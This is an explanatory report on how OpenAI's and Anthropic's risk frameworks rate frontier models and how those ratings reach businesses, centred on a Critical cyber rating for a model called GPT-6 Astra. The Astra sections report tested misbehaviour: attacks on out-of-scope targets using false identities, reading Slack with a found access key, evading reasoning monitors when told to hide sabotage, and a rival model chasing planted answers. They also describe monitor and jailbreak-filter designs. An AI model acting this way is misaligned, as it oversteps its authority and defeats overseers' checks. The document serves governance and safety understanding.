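# Frontier AI developers' risk tiers and what they require of the firms that use the models

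## What a risk tier is and how it reaches a customer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each developer compares its own new models with written descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, and assigns each model a risk tier. Under the developer's own rules, the tier determines which safeguards must be in place before release, who may use the model, and occasionally whether anyone outside the company gets access.

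Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and never deal with the developer directly. The business that uses the model is the deploying firm. It might be a hospital that drafts discharge letters with the model or a bank that uses it to search contracts. The deploying firm answers to a sector regulator, such as a banking supervisor or a health privacy authority, whose rules often predate these models by decades.

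### The if-then idea

The ratings are based on what policy writers call an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it this way: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the paper's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training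 to refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor store it.

Anthropic (2023) announced its policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, with ascending safety levels modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. A week later METR, which studies what AI models can do on their own and was then called ARC Evals, published a general outline for such policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to state which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections would contain them, how it would test for those abilities, whether it would pause if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its word.

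Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment. The sceptics expect to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also gave security and safety teams a deadline to plan for. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

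From the start, METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and said that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Because cautious developers might slow down while careless ones pressed on, it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limit if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. The clause is candid, but it loosens the commitment where competition is fiercest. OpenAI returned to the same problem on 30 November 2026, when it proposed common limits for the whole industry, under which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause that September.

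The early documents hardly mentioned customers. In 2023 Anthropic assured them that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products", and compared the policy to testing a car's safety before sale. That assurance no longer describes Anthropic's practice well, because some of its most capable models, which it labels Covered Models, now come with special rules on data retention and access.

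### From threat model to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the whole rating procedure in enough detail to follow. Other developers' procedures differ in detail, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The sequence is still a good guide to how developers arrive at a rating.

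A risk tier begins with a threat model, an account of how a model's ability could lead step by step to a disaster. For OpenAI, the disaster must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to bring about in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Three fields met these tests in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Fraud, biased decisions and bad medical advice are not among them, though they can hurt many people.

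From the threat model OpenAI derives a capability threshold. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the level called High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. (OpenAI has two levels that require safeguards, High and, above it, Critical.)

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software the testers have, to learn what a skilled attacker could extract if the refusals failed. Automated tests come first, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Slower work can follow, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since somebody may later find a better way to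 draw it out. Tests can also overstate ability, as the Carnegie Endowment piece points out, because a model may pass a test by having memorised similar problems in training.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. It uses judgment rather than a formula, weighing all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests.

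If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the planned release could lead to the harm, the defence against each, how well each defence works and how much risk remains. OpenAI names three broad defences against malicious users: a model that resists attempts to get round its refusals, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and "trust-based access", which limits the model to people unlikely to cause the harm. Customers will notice trust-based access most. The group may recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. For major releases, the company then publishes its results and reasoning, usually in a system card, and may redact parts.

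The safeguards attached to a tier can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before it moves to outside customers.

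The developer makes all of these judgements about its own product. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do. A firm that deploys a model therefore can't work out from the framework how a higher tier will affect its service. Outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators will examine alignment, monitoring and safeguards to check OpenAI's claims, but OpenAI will still decide its own models' ratings.

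### Ratings made as a precaution

A developer sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold before it knows whether the model has, usually saying that it "cannot rule out" the capability. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, so most tests use an easier task. A model that fails this task very probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer loses its evidence of safety well before it has evidence of danger. The Carnegie Endowment piece therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards that start when tests show that a model is close to the capability.

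In August 2026, OpenAI publicly treated an unreleased model, Astra, as potentially Critical in cybersecurity before formally rating it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that a few days of testing had left the company unable to rule out that level, at which a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had no Critical classification at that point. The formal rating came later. OpenAI had already taken a similar approach at a lower level. Coulton's news item *OpenAI* (2025) reported in December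 2025 that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk.

Restrictions can apply before a developer formally designates a model, so a customer who waits for the announcement may respond too late. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability does not mean it has found that the model has that capability.

### Four ratings that are easy to confuse

The word "risk" appears in several classifications that have little to do with one another.

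| Classification | Who sets it | What it sorts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | The developer | Models, by dangerous ability | OpenAI's High and Critical |
| EU AI Act risk class for uses | EU legislators | Uses of AI, by what is at stake for people | Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk; a spam filter is not |
| Compute threshold | Legislators | Models, by the amount of calculation in training | 10²⁶ operations in California, 10²⁵ in the EU |
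| Customer's own rating | The deploying firm | Its own uses, by the cost of an error | A bank ranks loan decisions above meeting notes |

The EU's classes for uses follow the job that the software does. One model can sit inside a high-risk credit-scoring system and a spam filter on the same afternoon, and its developer's tier is the same in both. (The EU Act also has a separate class for the most capable models themselves, models with systemic risk.)

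Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws use them as a rough way to decide which developers to cover, and they don't measure what a particular model can do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the two thresholds in the table and adds that California applies stricter requirements to developers whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

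*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk tier by expected harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. On its illustrative scale, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. According to the paper, developers have mostly tested capabilities instead, which is easier, although the danger also depends on who uses the model and in what setting. OpenAI's procedure partly addresses this because its Safeguards Report covers the risk of a particular release, but the High and Critical labels that newspapers report describe a model's capability, which is only part of its risk.

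A top capability tier therefore describes what a model could do in the wrong hands, not whether it is fit for lending or diagnosis. The tests behind a Critical cyber rating don't measure whether the model reads a scan correctly or treats loan applicants fairly, and a model that falls below every threshold may do both badly. The tier does matter in one way to a firm that lets a model with strong hacking skills act inside its own network. OpenAI calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative, as well as against malicious users, and such a firm has reason to ask about them. Those safeguards concern security, so the firm still has to find out by other means whether the model is good at the work.

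### Three routes to a customer

A risk tier reaches customers most directly through the developer's terms and product limits. The developer decides that a tier requires monitoring, refusals or restricting access to approved users, and writes this into the contract or builds it into the product. For example, if a developer puts its new model in its top cyber tier and reserves the most advanced security functions for approved customers, a hospital's security team has to apply for them. Both the contract and the software's limits bind the hospital. If it buys through a cloud reseller, it also has to check which of the developer's terms the reseller passes on.

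A government can also restrict a model directly. For example, it might order a developer to stop serving a named model to customers abroad, and an insurer in Lisbon would then lose the model its claims staff use. The order may cite the developer's tier as a reason, or it may rest on the government's own assessment without mentioning the tier. An order that does not depend on the tier will not lapse if the developer later changes its rating.

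The remaining route is the least visible because it triggers a duty the customer already had. Suppose a developer starts storing prompts for thirty days on its top-tier model, and a bank's supplier rules require a fresh review after any change in data handling. The bank then has to review the product again. The storage of prompts triggers that review, so the bank would have to do it even if the developer had made the change to save money.

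One can test a claim that a risk tier "requires" something of a deploying firm by asking whether the firm would still have that duty if the developer had made the same change to the product or its terms without the tier. If so, the duty comes from the contract or the sector's rules, and the tier only explains why the developer made the change.

Laws on developers' safety frameworks bind the developer and affect its customers indirectly, so they do not add a fourth route. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. A developer that could once have quietly skipped a promised restriction now has a legal reason to impose it.

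## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model its highest capability rating. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rules allow this because release depends on the safeguards as well as the rating, though critics doubt that outsiders can tell when the safeguards are good enough.

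### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and judged Astra under the second version, issued in April 2025. OpenAI rates each model separately in three fields, and Astra reached Critical only in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Field | High | Critical | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help | High, as a precaution |
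| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

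A hardened system has strong defences against attack, such as a fully updated browser. OpenAI also distinguishes the levels by the kind of disaster involved. A High model makes a familiar disaster more likely, such as terrorism with a known germ, while a Critical model could make an unprecedented one possible.

OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a High model. If the model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires OpenAI to guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company, since a model that can hack might evade the monitoring meant to contain it. For a Critical model, the safeguards must work during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

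For Critical models in all three fields, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes the High standard over several pages but contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating and judges the safeguards, but it has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under these rules, everyone with a formal say over Astra's rating and release worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

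Some press accounts still describe the 2023 version of the framework, which had four levels. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because it had not used them in running the framework. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which did not fit its definition of severe harm. Help Net Security still listed persuasion as one of the framework's risk areas in August 2026.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about its next models followed a steep rise in test scores, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

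In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the Critical rating, also dates the first such release to February, although some accounts name GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, as the first. OpenAI assessed Sol at High rather than Critical.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. It would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

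In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

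Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It also described the Critical rating as already made, while OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. The rating therefore can't fully explain the pause. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused the training, some of it Astra's, after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems.

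In August OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, and expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a probable breach of an important security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors.

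Smaller training runs resumed under the new controls. The largest planned run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced the rating.

### The evidence for the rating

A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's announcement follows the wording of the condition about unknown flaws, called zero-days because the software's makers have had no days to fix them. Most of the published evidence also concerns that condition.

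Astra's most quoted result, a score of 100% on ExploitBench, is also its least informative. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must use the flaw to build an attack that runs arbitrary code. Astra achieved its score even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. But the flaws were already public, and OpenAI suspects that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by using another published flaw that it recalled.

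OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra got its own code to run much more often than Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra couldn't have memorized the flaws in training.

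In another internal test, OpenAI gave the models 22 pieces of software similar to parts of its own systems. Nearly all had flaws their makers didn't know about. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks and gives no credit for partial progress.

In the tests closest to the threshold, Astra tried to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some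 of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. In its tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used severe, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

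The threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI has described only two such successes in any detail, and Irregular's result is evidence against the rating for the best-defended targets. A strict reader could conclude that Astra fell a little short. The Critical rating still seems reasonable, if cautious, because OpenAI treats every test as a lower bound and Astra broke a current browser in under two days without advice. OpenAI nonetheless states the rating as a finding, whereas it calls Astra's High rating in biology a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn.

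### Refusals and staying within scope

Before release, OpenAI had to show that attackers could not easily use Astra's skills and that Astra would not use them without permission. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, while Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over Sol, because in the similar tests described in the system card, automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the tricks. Customers are also protected by classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

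It is harder to test whether a model does only what it is permitted to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of each answer in the equipment around the test, where a model could reach it only by attacking systems outside its task. Sol made a serious attempt to reach the planted copy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems by legitimate means. OpenAI presented this as evidence that Astra stays within its authorised scope, and called Astra its most aligned model so far.

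The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented false identities, and made honest contributions first so that the projects' developers would trust it. Other language models simulated every tool and target, so nobody was harmed. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

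Differences between the tests could explain the gap. OpenAI planted its bait in a service next to the assigned target and checked for one kind of cheating. AISI left open a route to the whole simulated internet, and its original instructions didn't say whether Astra could use it. In the runs that AISI examined most closely, Astra constantly considered scope and often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often suspected that its surroundings were fake. AISI began follow-up experiments to find out whether Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this, in which case the result would tell us much less about the real world. But a model can be wrong about what is simulated, and AISI noted that other companies' models had called parts of their surroundings simulated before attacking systems that turned out to be real.

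The system card gives no figure for Sol on AISI's test, so the test can't show whether Astra or Sol behaves better. The result does suggest that Astra respects a limit far more often when the instructions state it explicitly. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to stress that a failure rate of zero in one test does not establish how a model will behave elsewhere.

The evidence from ordinary office work is more reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had the models take the next steps. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking anyone.

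Monitoring is supposed to catch such cases, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and the monitors read it. Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less revealing than Sol's, and Astra is much better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI's testers told it to hide sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning under such conditions, and the company relies mainly on having trained the model to behave well.

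### Why a Critical model could go on sale

The Critical label describes the model's capability without accounting for safeguards. The framework allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra's safeguards did so, after it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test them. If that judgement is right, the release follows the framework's rules despite the Critical rating.

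Critics object to the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High standard "super vague". It approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. It also found the security principles too general for anyone to assess how secure a model would be. Astra's release supports the complaint about assurance, because OpenAI announced that the model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts but did not say what score would have been too low.

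Astra's release fits the framework's rule on release better than its training fits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI can reply that it paused the riskiest training, wrote stricter security requirements, and resumed only the work that met them, and that it had not formally rated Astra Critical when it restarted its largest run. But the instruction calls for a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it needed one. The link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still leads to the April 2025 update. The announcement describes the dangers that safeguards for a Critical model must cover, but outsiders have no published standard to check those safeguards against.

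The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August might settle which standard a Critical model must meet, but no new version appears to have come out by late November 2026. OpenAI did publish an account of its safeguards on 18 November, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report says that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are working practices and don't settle which standard applies.

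### What changed for ordinary business users

Most firms that use Astra have no interest in hacking, but the safeguards that came with the rating still apply to them. Ordinary users can ask for defensive help, such as a security review of their own code. At launch OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access planned through a programme called Daybreak. A bank's software team could therefore ask Astra to look for a flaw in its payment system, but Astra might refuse to build an attack to demonstrate that the flaw was serious.

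If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring analyzes more of the account's activity together. *Path to Astra* doesn't explain how OpenAI makes that assessment, so a firm whose staff suddenly get more refusals than their peers may have trouble finding out why.

The change most likely to surprise a business is that OpenAI monitors Astra's own conduct whenever a customer's Astra uses tools, for instance to run code or search files. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop whatever looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the task pauses and the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. In the API, which lets a company's own software call the model, the task stops.

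OpenAI warned that false alarms could affect work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. For example, an insurer might have Astra sort claims overnight through the API. If the monitor mistakes a step for unauthorised behaviour, nobody is there to approve it, and the remaining claims will wait unless the insurer's software detects the interruption and restarts the job. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them.

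The monitor guards against a problem that appeared in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with its usual instructions to ask before taking important steps, Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for Sol. These were hard cases, so the rate in normal work should be lower, but a firm that lets Astra make payments has good reason to keep its own approval step.

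OpenAI applies all of these limits to customers through its product. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to protect a Critical model but places no duties on the firms that use it.

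## Anthropic's capability thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic assesses its Claude models under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). For more than two years, the policy worked much like OpenAI's framework. Models with dangerous abilities required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or release such models without them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and still defines dangerous abilities and reports on them, but its promise to hold a model back now depends largely on what its rivals do.

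### The AI Safety Levels

An AI Safety Level (ASL) originally described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to the safeguards, so that it could strengthen protection against one danger without moving the whole model into a higher class. Each level included a deployment standard to address misuse and a security standard to address theft of the model's weights.

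Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, is the most developed version of the design. ASL-2 safeguards, which then applied to every Anthropic model, had to stop most opportunistic attempts to steal the weights. ASL-3 added misuse safeguards that had to withstand persistent attempts to get around them, and security safeguards that had to protect the weights from attackers without state backing. Anthropic required both sets of ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, it required only the ASL-3 security safeguards and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue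 harmful goals of its own.

Two higher thresholds covered substantial help to a state's weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI development. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4, including security measures to protect the model weights from states, but it had not yet written that standard.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Later in May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The rule did not require proof that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

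Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for ASL-3 safeguards. Classifiers would check the user's prompt and the model's answer as the answer appeared. Slower monitoring would follow, in which a model that needs little compute would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Customers with a legitimate need could get looser filters once Anthropic had vetted their trustworthiness and purpose. An accountancy firm would probably not notice the filters, but a vaccine laboratory would, and might apply for an exemption. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

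### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, is based on a worry about careless rivals that METR had raised in 2023. Anthropic argued that the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace of development, while careful ones lost the chance to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

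Anthropic therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and still appeared to be in force in mid-November. It contains four thresholds, including two chemical and biological ones that Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

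| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
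| CB-2, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Make the same case for well-funded attackers with expert staff |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the systems' abilities, their behaviour and the monitoring in Risk Reports | Argue convincingly that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
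| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help to accelerate AI progress dramatically | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, and test the models' alignment | Also guard against state-backed attackers and the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

In 2025 Anthropic said that a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI development would require, at a minimum, security against theft by states, which was the old ASL-4 requirement. Anthropic now effectively only recommends comparable security, roughly level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, and promises research projects that might achieve it. It still uses the ASL levels to name protections already in place. For future models, it found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now prefers to describe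 the argument that a developer should be able to make.

Anthropic can also change a threshold, as it did with CB-2 in May 2026. Before then, a model met the definition if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the kind of specialist of whom there might be a few hundred worldwide, from the weapon's design to its release. A model that significantly helped such a team without replacing the specialist could have met the old definition but would not meet the new one. Anthropic said the new wording more closely matches the threat it worries about.

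The table has no row for cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic listed advanced cyber operations as an ability to watch but set no threshold, and version 3.4 doesn't set one either. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra therefore has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic does limit access to a model because of its hacking abilities in Project Glasswing, its programme of vetted access for defenders, but a customer can't trace such a limit to a cyber tier in the RSP.

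### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Because Anthropic no longer binds itself to a fixed list of safeguards, its public disclosures matter a great deal. It maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make one easier just because the company can't meet it.

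Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic met the goal on 6 October. It compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters from April to September. By April it had also finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards, which matters to customers who use its Covered Models.

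Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released, whereas a system card accompanies a particular model. It also covers any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The company must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

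Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates how such a case works. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that testers have missed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it expects. Claude also reviews the assessment, although a model's opinion of its own safety is weak evidence.

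The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve each report. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

Anthropic must send a report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which selects them with the Trust's approval.

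These are better terms than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic's executives decide whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes a review mandatory, and the reviewers can't stop a release.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the speed of AI research

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and saw no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research.

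The CB-1 finding requires Anthropic to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, exemptions for approved users, and continual testing in which staff and outsiders try to get around the filters. If the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend these protections to more kinds of use, so more researchers in legitimate laboratories might have had requests refused.

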